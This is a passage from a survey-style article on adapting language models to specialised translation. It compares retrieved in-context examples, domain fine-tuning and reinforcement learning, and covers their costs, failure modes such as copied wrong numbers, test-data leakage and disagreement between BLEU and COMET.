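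The overall gain on COMET was small, and similar examples hardly beat random ones. For Albanian, similar examples raised BLEU from 36.5 to 42.2 but lowered COMET from 90.3 to 86.2. Moerman and colleagues warn that COMET is less reliable for low-resource languages, but this warning can't explain the drop in Romanian, from 91.5 to 89.3.

They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with 15 similar examples, with ModernMT, an adaptive translation system. For each request, such a system finds similar sentences in the translation memory and briefly adjusts its parameters to them. ModernMT averaged 66.6 chrF and Gemini 65.4. Gemini scored higher in German, Spanish, Farsi, Turkish, Albanian and Tigrinya, but its lead was under 0.3 points in three of these languages and large only in Tigrinya (43.0 against 34.3). Bilingual experts had earlier judged ModernMT's Tigrinya too poor for residents to use,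 and nobody has checked whether Gemini's is good enough.

Moerman and colleagues don't report Gemini's scores without examples in this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the 358 sentences contributed. For ModernMT, the memory added 3.2 points on average.

### How many examples to include

In most of these experiments, performance levels off at about five examples or fewer. In the study by Mutal and colleagues, two or three were enough for the reviews and health articles, and four or five for the dialogues. Aycock and Bawden's software score rose from 67.4 without examples to 72.3 with one topic example, 74.5 with three and 74.9 with five.

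TranslateGemma 27B reached 61.3 chrF with five similar examples and peaked at 62.3 with twelve. Its COMET score peaked at 89.8 with five examples, then fell to 88.2 with twenty, the same score as with none. But BLEU was still about three points higher with twenty examples than with five. The extra examples seem to have brought the wording closer to the references without making the translations better. The 12B version showed no fall in COMET, so the fall may be specific to the 27B model.

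The Bayesian account of examples predicts that performance will plateau early, since a few sentences are enough to identify the task and the domain. An early plateau is less plausible when the model has to learn words or phrases from the prompt, because each additional example can supply something new. This may be why XGLM kept improving with more retrieved examples when Agrawal and colleagues tested it on IT text.

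Languages that a model hardly knows are the extreme case. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,000 examples to translate from English into ten such languages, including Efik, Ladin and Emakhuwa. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and pairs of words.

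| Examples | Random | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Scores kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. In Oro, a Nigerian language, the score with random examples rose from 23.3 with five to 42.9 with 1,000. Fifty examples found by BM25 worked as well as 250 random ones. The two methods tied at 1,000 examples because the pool had only 1,012 sentences, so both prompts contained nearly all of it. Using fewer examples saves money because longer prompts cost more, and the experiments used over $30,000 of paid model access.

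Lu and colleagues also tested whether a large number of examples can compensate for the wrong domain. The original examples came from the same Wikipedia-based collection as the test sentences. For seven of the languages, the researchers replaced these examples with Bible verses, again chosen by BM25. Scores with Bible verses levelled off or fell as more examples were added, while scores with in-domain examples continued to rise. Bible verses helped some languages, particularly Efik and Ibibio, more than others, but did worse than in-domain text in all seven.

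In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with up to a million tokens of examples. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Javanese and Sundanese. Quality levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, or roughly 130 to 500 sentence pairs, judging by a sample prompt that fits eight pairs into about 1,000 tokens. That is well below the million-token maximum, but still far more than the usual five examples.

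Even the largest gains were small. For English to Javanese, the Nemotron model rose from 35.8 to 39.9 chrF++ with about 32,000 tokens of translated pairs, and the Qwen model rose from 29.8 to 32.5 with about 65,000. Scores dropped as the prompt grew from half the maximum length to the full length, and in some of Qwen's tests they fell to or below the level without examples. Qwen's outputs also became much longer, a sign that it was no longer handling the prompt properly.

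Salim and colleagues also tried Javanese and Sundanese instructions with their answers, which contain no translations. With these, Nemotron scored 38.9 on English-to-Javanese translation, only a point below the best result with translated pairs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing more of the language rather than from seeing paired sentences.

Data quality may also have limited the gains. GPT-5 produced the English side of the pairs from existing Javanese and Sundanese text, some of which was poor. In one published prompt, a Javanese sentence still begins with an English instruction. Lu and colleagues found that open models also sometimes failed with 500 or 1,000 examples, while the stronger commercial models mostly kept improving. Both the model and the data could therefore explain why the two studies differ.

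Neither study tested specialised text in a language that the model knew well. A model already knows German, so for German software strings, hundreds of random examples would mostly repeat what the first few had shown. Adding examples is more likely to help if they contain product terms or phrases that the model hasn't yet seen.

### The order of the examples

Researchers disagree about whether the most similar example should come first or last. Mutal and colleagues put it last, next to the sentence to translate, while Moerman and colleagues put it first. The order seems to matter little. Zebaze and colleagues found no significant difference when they reversed the order of their retrieved examples, and Lu and colleagues found no clear effect from sorting examples by length, in either direction.

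Order matters more when the examples are a poor fit. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) describes a test of every order of four examples, in which BLEU varied noticeably with random examples but less with examples chosen for their performance on the task. For retrieved examples, Agrawal and colleagues found the clearest effect on medical text, where the best match worked better when it came first. It is therefore worth quickly checking the order on a development set, but finding a good match matters much more.

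## Training models to use examples, and training on the domain instead

A general language model learns to use examples as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Developers can also train this ability directly by attaching similar translations to the training sentences. Or they can train the model on text from the domain, as SAP did with Llama 2, and leave examples out of the prompt.

### Conventional models that read past translations

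Training models to use examples is older than prompting. In *Neural Fuzzy Repair*, Bulté and Tezcan (2019) attached the translations of fuzzy matches to the input of a conventional translation model, with little change to the network's design. For the file message, the input would contain "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden" together with "The file could not be saved". The correct output, "The file could not be opened", differs from the attached English by one word. From many such inputs, the model can learn which attached words to copy and which to replace.

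Conventional models without this training handle examples badly. In *Neural Machine Translation Models Can Learn to be Few-shot Learners*, Reinauer, Simianer and colleagues (2023) tested an English-German model on eight corpora, including the five in the multi-domain benchmark. They put similar English sentences before the new one and gave the decoder the German translations of those sentences as the start of its output, leaving only the new sentence to translate. For 8 to 9% of sentences, the model ended its output without translating the new sentence.

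They then trained the model further on about 450,000 pairs of news commentary, each with similar pairs attached. The loss is the usual one, except that the model also sees the examples *E*:

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log P(y_t | E, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1); θ)
```

The sum covers only the tokens of the new translation. An earlier method also included the tokens of the example translations, which trained the model to predict text that it would always be given. The two versions scored about the same. Reinauer and colleagues stopped this training early so that the model would learn the new format without adapting to news text.

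For comparison, they also trained the model on each domain, using adapters, which are small layers added to a frozen network. These are the results for translating the benchmark's IT text into German, with BLEU first and COMET second:

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.3 / 81.5 | 35.9 / 77.0 | 31.9 / 72.0 |
| Trained on IT text | 39.6 / 84.0 | 36.7 / 76.2 | 32.8 / 73.0 |
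| Trained on news with examples | – | 34.6 / 82.7 | 33.5 / 81.0 |
| Trained on news, then IT, both with examples | – | 41.4 / 84.2 | 40.9 / 83.0 |
| Falcon-40B, a general language model | – | 31.5 / 79.9 | 40.1 / 83.8 |

Training on news with examples almost eliminated the empty translations but improved the IT scores only slightly. Training on IT text helped much more, as long as the prompt had no examples. With one example, the domain-trained models left 20% of translations empty across the eight corpora. Training on the domain with examples attached gave the best IT result and removed the empty translations completely.

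Compared with domain training alone, that combination added 1.8 BLEU points on IT text and 7.4 on law, but less than half a COMET point on either, so most of the benefit is evidently in the wording. Reinauer and colleagues give an example from the catalogue of ASICS, a sportswear company. The new sentence, about a women's tennis shoe, includes the phrase "strive for every point", and the training data has the same sentence about the men's version. The model trained only on the domain produced a reasonable German sentence, but with a different construction. The model trained with examples repeated the stored translation and changed "Herren" (men) to "Damen" (women).

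They counted how often this worked for ASICS sentences that differ from a stored one by a single word. The model trained with examples matched the reference exactly in 75% of cases, compared with 57% for the model trained only on the domain and 2% for the original model. A paraphrase isn't a mistake, but a company that sells two versions of a shoe probably wants their descriptions to match.

### Fine-tuning can weaken the use of examples

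Language models can also get worse at using examples when developers fine-tune them on prompts that contain none. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* tested this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune them on general text. Each training prompt had an instruction and a source sentence, but no examples.

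After fine-tuning on as few as 2,000 training pairs, the 7B model translated general text better without examples than the original model did with five. It also stopped adding unwanted text after the translation. But when the researchers put five random examples from a specialised domain in the prompt, the fine-tuned model's scores usually fell. They therefore repeated the fine-tuning with between zero and five random examples in each training prompt. The table shows COMET scores for the 7B model, averaged over the language pairs tested in each domain.

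| Domain | Ordinary fine-tuning, no examples | Ordinary fine-tuning, five examples | Fine-tuning with examples, no examples | Fine-tuning with examples, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 81.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Law | 82.5 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| COVID-19 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Customer service chat | 86.3 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 86.9 |

Fine-tuning with examples stopped the losses and slightly improved the translations made without examples. The gains from examples were tiny, but the examples were chosen at random, and random examples from the right domain had also helped little in earlier experiments.

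The averages don't show some severe failures. The researchers counted sentences that the model translated well without examples (above 30 BLEU) but got almost completely wrong when given examples (below 3 BLEU). This happened to 2.7% of legal sentences after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.05% after fine-tuning with examples.

When the examples did help, they could supply a term. German law abbreviates genetically modified organisms as "GVO". The model fine-tuned with examples left "GVO" in its English translation when the prompt contained no examples, but wrote "GMOs" when it did.

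The 13B model was much less affected. After ordinary fine-tuning, five examples changed its COMET score by at most 0.3 points in eight of nine combinations of domain and language, and raised it by 0.7 in the ninth. Larger models may keep the ability better, though two sizes of one model from 2023 are weak evidence. None of the tests used software text.

### Software text with retrieved examples

Bouthors and colleagues did test software text in their 2026 study of phrase lists. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 160,000 sentence pairs, 10,000 from each of 16 combinations of language and domain. Each training prompt had up to three examples, retrieved by BM25 and edit distance. They tested the model on translating GNOME text from English into French. The fine-tuning data had no GNOME text, but it included KDE software text in German and Ukrainian.

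These are the GNOME results, with BLEU first and COMET second. The last two versions write a list of phrases before translating, as explained below.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 44.6 / 85.6 | 55.7 / 84.3 | 57.4 / 85.7 |
| Fine-tuned with examples | 45.9 / 86.0 | 64.4 / 89.4 | 65.4 / 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned to list phrases first | 46.7 / 86.5 | 64.8 / 89.6 | 65.6 / 90.1 |
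| Fine-tuned to list phrases and write a draft | 44.1 / 86.7 | 65.6 / 89.6 | 66.4 / 90.1 |

One in-context example raised the untuned model's BLEU score by 11 points but lowered its COMET score by 1.3. Its MetricX score also got worse, from 1.68 to 2.21. The model produced more of the reference's wording, but the translations were apparently worse. After fine-tuning, one example added 18.5 BLEU points and 3.4 COMET points, and also improved the MetricX score.

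When the prompt had no examples, fine-tuning changed the scores by only 1.3 BLEU points and 0.4 COMET points. This suggests the model had mostly learned to use examples, an ability that carried over to a new corpus, rather than how to translate GNOME text. The result is much better than Reinauer and colleagues got on IT text by training a conventional model on news with examples. The difference could be because Qwen3 is larger, because it already had some ability to use examples, or because its fine-tuning data included other software text.

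The benchmark's IT text, translated into German, shows a similar pattern. One example lowered the untuned model's COMET score from 79.9 to 74.5, but raised the fine-tuned model's from 82.7 to 84.0. The fine-tuning data included this IT corpus, so the fine-tuned model may also have learned from the domain itself.

### Listing the matching phrases first

The phrase lists for training came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which did the following for each sentence:

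1. It split the source into small units of meaning.
2. It translated each unit, using the retrieved examples where possible.
3. It joined the translations into a draft.

Suppose the source sentence is "The folder could not be opened" and the search finds "The folder could not be deleted", translated as "Le dossier n'a pas pu être supprimé". The list would pair "The folder" with "Le dossier" and "could not be" with "n'a pas pu être", both from the example. The model would have to translate "opened" itself, as "ouvert".

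The larger model wasn't given the reference translation, because in early trials it copied phrases from the reference instead of the examples. The smaller model then learned to write the list, the draft or both before its final translation.

The phrase lists raised scores on GNOME by 0.4 BLEU points and 0.2 COMET points with one example. With three examples, the average gain across the 16 combinations in the fine-tuning data was the same. The gains were fairly consistent but well below the score differences that Kocmi and colleagues found necessary for reliable agreement with human judges. Fine-tuning with examples mattered far more on GNOME than the lists did.

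The lists helped most when the examples had little in common with the new sentence. Bouthors and colleagues measured the share of words in the reference that also occurred in the translation of at least one example. When this share was high, there was usually a very close match that the ordinary fine-tuned model could already use well. When it was low, any useful phrase was surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text, and they argue that listing the phrases helped the model find it.

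That's plausible, but the lists also improved GNOME translations by 0.5 COMET points when there were no examples, more than they did with one or three. The model also used the examples less than it was meant to. When a source phrase occurred word for word in an example, the model's translation of it matched the example's only about 35% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger model. This supports the earlier guess that some of the benefit comes from translating a sentence in parts, which would also help most when no close match is available.

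The drafts were less useful. They mostly joined the listed phrases together and scored only about 30 BLEU. Drafting generally lowered scores on domains from the fine-tuning data, though it raised BLEU on GNOME.

The lists help translators by showing which parts of a translation came from the memory. But the model's final sentence may not follow its list, so translators still have to check that sentence.

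### Combining domain training with retrieval

Training on a domain and retrieving from it can overlap, since both may supply the same terms. *Enhancing sLLM Translation for the Construction Domain via Fine-tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu and Kim, 2026) compares the two on instructions for Korean building sites. These instructions contain slang that general systems often get wrong, such as "gakkumok", a timber brace. A small conventional model fine-tuned on the domain translated "gakkumok" as "curtain".

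They used Gemma 3 4B, a language model small enough for a handheld device. The fine-tuned version learned from 500 sentence pairs built around 50 slang terms. The retrieval version looked up the terms in a dictionary and added their translations to the prompt, without any example sentences. The test set had 250 other sentences built around the same terms.

| Gemma 3 4B | COMET | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
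| No help | 77.0 | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| Terms in the prompt | 84.6 | 15.7 | 55.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 83.3 | 23.4 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with terms in the prompt | 83.2 | 23.2 | 59.3 |

Retrieval scored highest on COMET, and fine-tuning did much better on BLEU. GPT-4 wrote the Korean sentences, and the English references came from ChatGPT and Gemini, with corrections. The fine-tuned model could therefore learn the phrasing of those systems, which a dictionary doesn't provide. The test was also built from the dictionary's own entries, which gave retrieval ideal conditions. With only 250 artificial sentences and no significance test, retrieval's lead of 1.3 COMET points is uncertain.

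Combining fine-tuning with term hints gave no improvement. Yu and Kim think this is because the fine-tuned model already knew the terms. The model may also have become worse at using term hints, as LLaMA did with examples, because it apparently never saw hints during training.

Combining domain training with help in the prompt has worked better when the training prompts contained the same kind of help as the final prompts. In *DragFT*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three 13-billion-parameter models on 60,000 pairs per domain, with up to two retrieved examples in each prompt. They also replaced known terms in the source with their translations, so a Chinese sentence about server cables contained the English words "mounting ear plate" and "connector" when the model read it.

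They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the scores for one of the models, Tigerbot, with BLEU first and COMET second. The IT text was translated into English from Chinese, and the rest from German.

| Training and prompts | IT | Law | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no help | 25.8 / 82.5 | 32.6 / 81.3 | 36.4 / 81.1 |
| Terms only | 41.5 / 84.4 | 48.5 / 83.8 | 43.2 / 84.0 |
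| Terms and random examples | 39.4 / 80.4 | 50.8 / 85.7 | 46.0 / 84.4 |
| Retrieved examples only | 42.3 / 84.0 | 48.7 / 84.0 | 44.6 / 83.7 |
| Terms and retrieved examples | 45.5 / 85.6 | 54.7 / 87.4 | 49.6 / 85.2 |

Terms and retrieved examples each improved the results when the other was already present. Random examples helped in law and medicine but lowered COMET by 4 points in IT, compared with using no examples. The IT corpus combines documents from several companies, so a random pair may follow another company's conventions, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

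They also gave the same terms and examples to GPT-4o without training it. On IT text, this raised its scores from 31.2 to 39.8 BLEU and from 85.4 to 86.7 COMET. It scored higher than the fine-tuned Tigerbot on COMET but almost 6 points lower on BLEU. The share of terms it translated correctly rose from 73% to 84%, compared with 80% for Tigerbot. A strong general model with good prompts can therefore match a smaller trained one on meaning and terms, though the trained one stays closer to the references' wording.

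### Reinforcement learning across domains

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on several domains at once. Ye and colleagues use it in PAMT, which trains a model to reason about a translation before writing it. They argue that written reasoning can lead a model away from the right terms and style because earlier methods reward the final translation or the reasoning as a whole, without identifying which steps helped. PAMT is meant to fix this by rewarding individual steps.

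The model first learns from about 7,000 translations with written reasoning, produced by DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 20,000 sentence pairs. It makes eight attempts at each sentence, and training favours attempts that earn more than the average reward. Most of the reward depends on the quality of the final translation, which is the average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference. The model also gets a smaller reward for each step of its reasoning:

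```
φ_k = log P_ref(y | x, z_1, …, z_k)

r_k = φ_k − φ_(k−1)
```

Here *x* is the source, *y* the reference translation, and *z_1* to *z_k* the reasoning steps so far. *P_ref* comes from a frozen copy of the model. A step's reward is positive if the step makes the reference translation more probable. Suppose the model concludes in one step that "Ordner" means a folder because the text is about software, and this raises the probability of the reference from 0.02 to 0.06. The reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the model chooses "directory" in the next step and the probability drops to 0.03, the reward for that step is about −0.7.

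The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on sentence pairs. The unseen domains are conversation, e-commerce, social media, cultural topics and sentences that require common sense.

| Model | German-English IT, BLEU | Five unseen domains, BLEU | Five unseen domains, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 30.5 | 30.3 | 83.5 |
| 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.6 | 27.8 | 82.7 |
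| Qwen2.5 7B, PAMT | 39.1 | 32.7 | 84.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better on IT text, including on COMET (84.1 against 83.8), but it lowered the scores on unseen domains, whereas PAMT raised them. The SAP models improved on general text after fine-tuning, but they started from the older Llama 2, which had more room to improve at translation in general.

The step rewards contributed only a small part of PAMT's gain. Without them, the scores on unseen domains fell by 0.7 BLEU points and 0.3 COMET points. The scores may overstate how well the method works, because Ye and colleagues based the training rewards on the same metrics they used for evaluation.

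Models that relied on training alone also still often missed the expected terms. On the WMT terminology sentences, without term lists, the best PAMT model produced the expected term 43% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Data, cost, speed and upkeep

Retrieval is the easiest option when there is little data. Moerman and colleagues got useful gains from a memory of 358 sentences. Training can also work with small corpora if they are narrow and repetitive. ASICS had only 1,400 training sentences, yet adapters raised the conventional model's score from 34.5 to 41.2 BLEU, and training with examples attached raised it to 48.8. Larger and more varied material needs more training data. SAP's fine-tuned models kept improving up to hundreds of thousands of segments.

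Training is mostly a one-time cost, while examples add to the cost of every request. With five examples, a prompt contains eleven sentences instead of one. The extra length hardly matters for an occasional document, but for millions of interface strings it can make a small trained model cheaper. Zheng and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, while Ye and colleagues used eight A100s for about nine hours for the reinforcement learning alone.

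Small models are also usually faster. Falcon-40B came close to the domain-trained conventional model on IT text, but it produced only 2.6 tokens per second with one example. Current hardware and software are much faster, but a large model still needs more computation per token than a small one. Generating phrase lists or written reasoning before the translation also slows a model down.

Retrieval is easier to keep up to date than a model trained on the domain. Yu and Kim keep each term in its own text file, so a new term takes effect as soon as someone adds a file. A model trained on the domain needs further training to learn a feature's new name, and may keep using the old one until then. A translation memory also needs maintenance, because old pairs can reintroduce the old name.

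For software that changes with every release, the GNOME results suggest a compromise of fine-tuning a small model once to use examples, then updating only the translation memory. The model would not need retraining for each new product, and it would use the examples much better than an untuned model of the same size. So far the evidence comes from one model and one unseen corpus, and nobody has compared this approach with a current large model given the same examples.

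## When examples fail, do harm or only raise the score

Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always improve the translation. The examples may contain nothing useful, or they may cause a mistake. They may also raise the score by bringing the output closer to the reference translation, without making it better for a reader.

### When examples make no difference

Examples help little when a model already handles a text well. In the asylum centre messages, Moerman and colleagues found no significant chrF difference between similar and random examples in Spanish, Romanian or Albanian. Examples can also fail because no stored sentence is close to the input, or because several translations are equally valid, as in the Koran corpus.

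An average score may not show how often this happens. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether to search before translating each text. The model learned to make this decision through reinforcement learning, as in PAMT, by comparing attempts with and without a search. The search returned idiom explanations or background documents rather than translated examples, but the same decision applies to using a translation memory.

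The table compares this model with versions that never searched or always searched, on texts that require background knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked and weighted the errors. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Search | English to Chinese | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −5.10 | −7.14 |
| Always | −4.98 | −6.86 |
| When the model chooses | −4.58 (52% of texts) | −5.98 (43% of texts) |

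Searching every time was barely better than never searching, presumably because good and bad search results nearly cancelled out. Claude judged only 56% of the retrieved documents useful for Chinese and 73% for German. The three versions were also trained differently, so the choice of when to search may not explain the whole gap.

Stronger models are also unreliable at deciding when to search. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated and decided for itself when to search, its German error score went from −1.25 without searches to −1.27. When the small trained model decided for it, the score improved to −1.04, with searches for a quarter of the texts. On Chinese idioms, which Claude already translated well, neither approach improved the error score.

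### Corrupted examples

An example can have a mistake in the source sentence, in the translation, or in the way the two are paired. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, corrupted each of these separately. They gave GPT-3 models up to eight good examples from news and tested 100 sentences in each direction between English and German or Russian.

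Jumbling the words of the source sentences in the examples made almost no difference. One GPT-3.5 model translating into German scored 83.8 on COMETKiwi with clean examples and 83.9 with jumbled sources. Jumbling the words of the translations lowered the score to 73.3. In some tests, jumbled translations were much worse than no examples. Swapping the translations between examples also did harm, and the harm increased with the number of examples.

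Raunak and colleagues conclude that a model learns mostly from the target side of the examples and very little from the source side. But the jumbled source sentences still contained all their words, so the model could tell what each example was about. The researchers also didn't choose examples for their resemblance to the new sentence. When an example nearly matches the new sentence, the model has to compare the two source sentences to see what to change, so errors on the source side could matter much more.

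Chitale and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on examples with more realistic damage, such as missing characters, words run together by a scanner, and duplicated words. Damaged translations usually hurt more than damaged sources, though two fine-tuned models, ALMA and BLOOMZ, were also sensitive to damaged sources. Oddly, Llama 2 7B translated better with damaged examples than with clean ones.

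The bad examples did the most damage when they came last in the prompt, next to the new sentence. Agrawal and colleagues found the same with one very good and one very bad example. The good one alone gave 32.1 BLEU. Adding the bad one before it lowered the score only to 31.4, but adding it after the good one lowered the score to 25.5. Any unreliable examples should therefore go first.

Correct examples can also make a translation worse if they are only loosely related to the sentence being translated. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports that the model Hermes's translations into Konkani, a language of western India, were best with three examples and got worse with more.

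Chitale and colleagues tested whether models would copy a wrong answer by splitting the answer across two examples in the prompt. One example paired a sentence with its English translation, and another paired that English with its translation into the target language. The model then had to translate the original sentence into the target language. When the researchers replaced the target-language translation with an unrelated one, the BLOOM models and ALMA often copied it. Llama 2 7B Chat mostly didn't, but it had also failed to use the correct answer when the prompt contained it. Among these small models, the ones that could use a correct answer also seemed more likely to copy a wrong one.

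### Copying the wrong detail

Chitale and colleagues didn't test changed numbers or names, which are a more likely problem with a translation memory. Suppose a manual contains the new sentence "Version 5.2 löscht Sicherungen nach 30 Tagen nicht automatisch", with the reference translation "Version 5.2 does not automatically delete backups after 30 days." The memory holds a sentence that differs in one word, and the model copies its stored translation unchanged. The table shows three invented cases, with BLEU calculated as in the earlier file-message example.

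| Difference | Match | Match without numbers | Copied translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | 89% | 100% | Version 5.1 does not automatically delete backups after 30 days. | 80.7 |
| Number of days | 89% | 100% | Version 5.2 does not automatically delete backups after 90 days. | 74.2 |
| Missing "nicht" | 89% | 86% | Version 5.2 automatically deletes backups after 30 days. | 42.5 |

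All three translations are wrong, and the last could cause someone to lose data or run out of disk space. Yet a correct paraphrase, "In version 5.2, backups are not automatically deleted after 30 days", scores only 26.9.

The third column matters because some systems ignore numbers when they search. *Augmenting Large Language Model Translators via Translation Memories* (2023) describes a search that removes numbers and punctuation before calculating the match. This makes sense if the model then inserts the right number, but a 100% match may still have different numbers or punctuation.

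It isn't clear how often models make this mistake. In the published examples, they mostly replace the part that differs. Given an example leaflet heading translated as "HOW TO TAKE SINGULAIR", XGLM correctly wrote "HOW TO TAKE EVOLTRA" for another medicine. But GPT-3.5 changed "subparagraph 1" to "paragraph 1" when it matched the style of retrieved legal sentences. In the asylum messages, many of the closest matches differ from the new sentence in a date or time, and an average chrF score can't show whether a model ever copied the date or time from the match.

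*Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what models do when the prompt contradicts the source. The models translated sentences containing idioms, with a correct or incorrect explanation of each idiom in the prompt. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5 7B over ten language pairs. Fidelity is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the translation conveys the idiom's meaning.

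| Explanation in the prompt | For the Finnish "kankkulan kaivoon" | Fidelity | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 | 65.3 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 72.8 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 66.0 |
| Distorted | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 66.4 |

When the prompt gave the opposite of an idiom's meaning, fidelity fell well below where it was with no explanation, and the model was more confident in its translation of the idiom. Written reasoning didn't prevent the drop. Given the opposite meaning, Qwen3 8B scored 0.8 when it answered directly and 0.4 when it reasoned first. Its reasoning often contradicted the false explanation, but it used the explanation anyway.

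COMET scores were slightly higher when the explanation gave the opposite meaning than when there was no explanation, so COMET can fail to detect a reversed meaning. Linguists rated a sample of Finnish-English translations made without explanations, and their ratings correlated at 0.42 with COMET and 0.92 with the fidelity score.

Idioms are a hard case because a model that doesn't know one has good reason to trust the explanation, whereas the meaning of "nicht" in a software string is clear. But Sun and colleagues saw similar trends in a smaller test on terminology, and with Claude Sonnet 4 on idioms, so a model may also follow an outdated term in a translation memory.

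Training can make a model less likely to follow false explanations, but it can also worsen translations when the explanation is correct. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on false explanations paired with correct translations. For French idioms, this raised fidelity from 0.7 to 1.8 when the explanation was false, but lowered it from 2.5 to 2.2 when it was correct. A simpler safeguard for numbers and versions is a program that checks whether those in the source also appear in the translation. A missing negation is harder to detect automatically.

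### Near-duplicates and leaked test data

The 2020 split of the multi-domain benchmark keeps identical sentences out of the test sets, but not near-duplicates. Agrawal and colleagues measured how much the stored translation of the top search result overlapped with the reference. The overlap averaged 32 BLEU for medical text, 34 for law and 19 for IT. So a program that returned the stored translation would score about as well on medicine and law as XGLM did with one static example (31 and 32). The comparison is rough because the overlap figures are averages over sentences, while XGLM's scores are pooled.

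Real translation memories contain near-duplicates too, so a system should get credit for using them. But a test set drawn at random from the same files as the memory probably has more of them than a new product's text would. SAP's test set is more realistic in this respect because it imitates new material.

Leaked test data is a different problem, because the model has already seen the references in training. To measure the effect, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and added test sentences from WMT 2023 to the training data. They first removed the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in their public training data.

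Adding test sentences and their translations to the training data raised BLEU on those sentences by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Scores on the WMT 2024 test, which was not in the training data, rose far less, so the models had mostly memorised the answers. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations had a small and inconsistent effect.

A leak can also raise scores for language pairs that weren't in the leaked data. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) shows this with FLORES, which has the same sentences in about 200 languages. A model that has seen a German test sentence paired with English may reproduce it when asked to translate the same sentence from another language. BLOOMZ was trained on FLORES, so Chitale and colleagues used a newer test set for Indian languages.

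Leakage could make the measured benefit of examples either too small or too large. If a model has memorised the references, its score without examples is already too high, and examples have less to add. Li and colleagues didn't check for leaks, but they point out that retrieved examples still improved COMET scores on the benchmark, so the models can't simply have memorised the paired translations. Examples from the same corpus might also help a model recall text it has partly memorised, which would make them look more useful than they are. Li and colleagues suggest testing on text newer than the model, which would show whether leakage has distorted the measured benefit.

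### House style and conflicting scores

Matching the reference's style raises a translation's BLEU score, even when readers wouldn't care about the difference. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the example in the prompt contained "we're", and XGLM translated "Es ist eine andere Unternehmenskultur" as "It's a different corporate culture." The reference has "It is", so the contraction lowered the score. An example without contractions would probably have raised it, but the translation would have been no better.

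A model trained on reference translations has the same advantage. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, one such model beat their selective model on BLEU for English to Chinese (55.4 against 52.4) but had a worse error score (−5.40 against −4.58). However, the selective model also had an advantage, because half of its reward for translation quality came from COMET and none from BLEU.

Sometimes BLEU rises while COMET falls, as happened on GNOME text with an untuned model. This can mean that the examples helped most sentences a little and made a few much worse. Suppose they raise COMET by 1 point for 90 sentences out of 100 but lower it by 20 points for the other 10, because the model copied something irrelevant. Average COMET then falls by 1.1 points, but BLEU may still rise because the model copied other phrases correctly.

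COMET may also be wrong, especially in languages with little data in its training set. For Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya, Moerman and colleagues found almost no correlation between chrF and COMET. A second neural metric, such as MetricX in the GNOME test, helps to separate the two explanations, as does reading the sentences whose COMET scores fell most.

A software company might reply that it pays translators precisely to match its house style. Moslem and colleagues describe fuzzy matches as approved translations that help a system keep to the required terms and preferred style. A button, for instance, must have the same name in the manual as on the screen. Agrawal and colleagues say that reusing approved sentence templates can reduce the risk of errors in medical, legal and IT text.

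This is a good argument when the references follow the conventions the company wants in future translations, as SAP's probably do. It is less convincing for the benchmark's IT corpus, which combines the work of volunteers on several projects, or for the Koran corpus. Term accuracy and editing effort measure what a company gains more directly. GPT-4o's term accuracy improved when Zheng and colleagues gave it both terms and examples, although that test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

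### Human ratings and language coverage

Few studies have asked people to rate translations made with retrieved examples, and those ratings are less favourable than the automatic scores. The linguists in Moslem and colleagues' study saw little or no benefit from similar examples, and the judges in the PaLM study found that similar examples from web-crawled data led to worse translations than random ones. Both studies used models from 2022 or 2023, and neither tested software text. But SAP's check by translators covered software text, and it largely agreed with the automatic scores.

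Moerman and colleagues (2026) used only automatic metrics. They say that human evaluation is needed, but that qualified evaluators are very hard to find for languages such as Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya.

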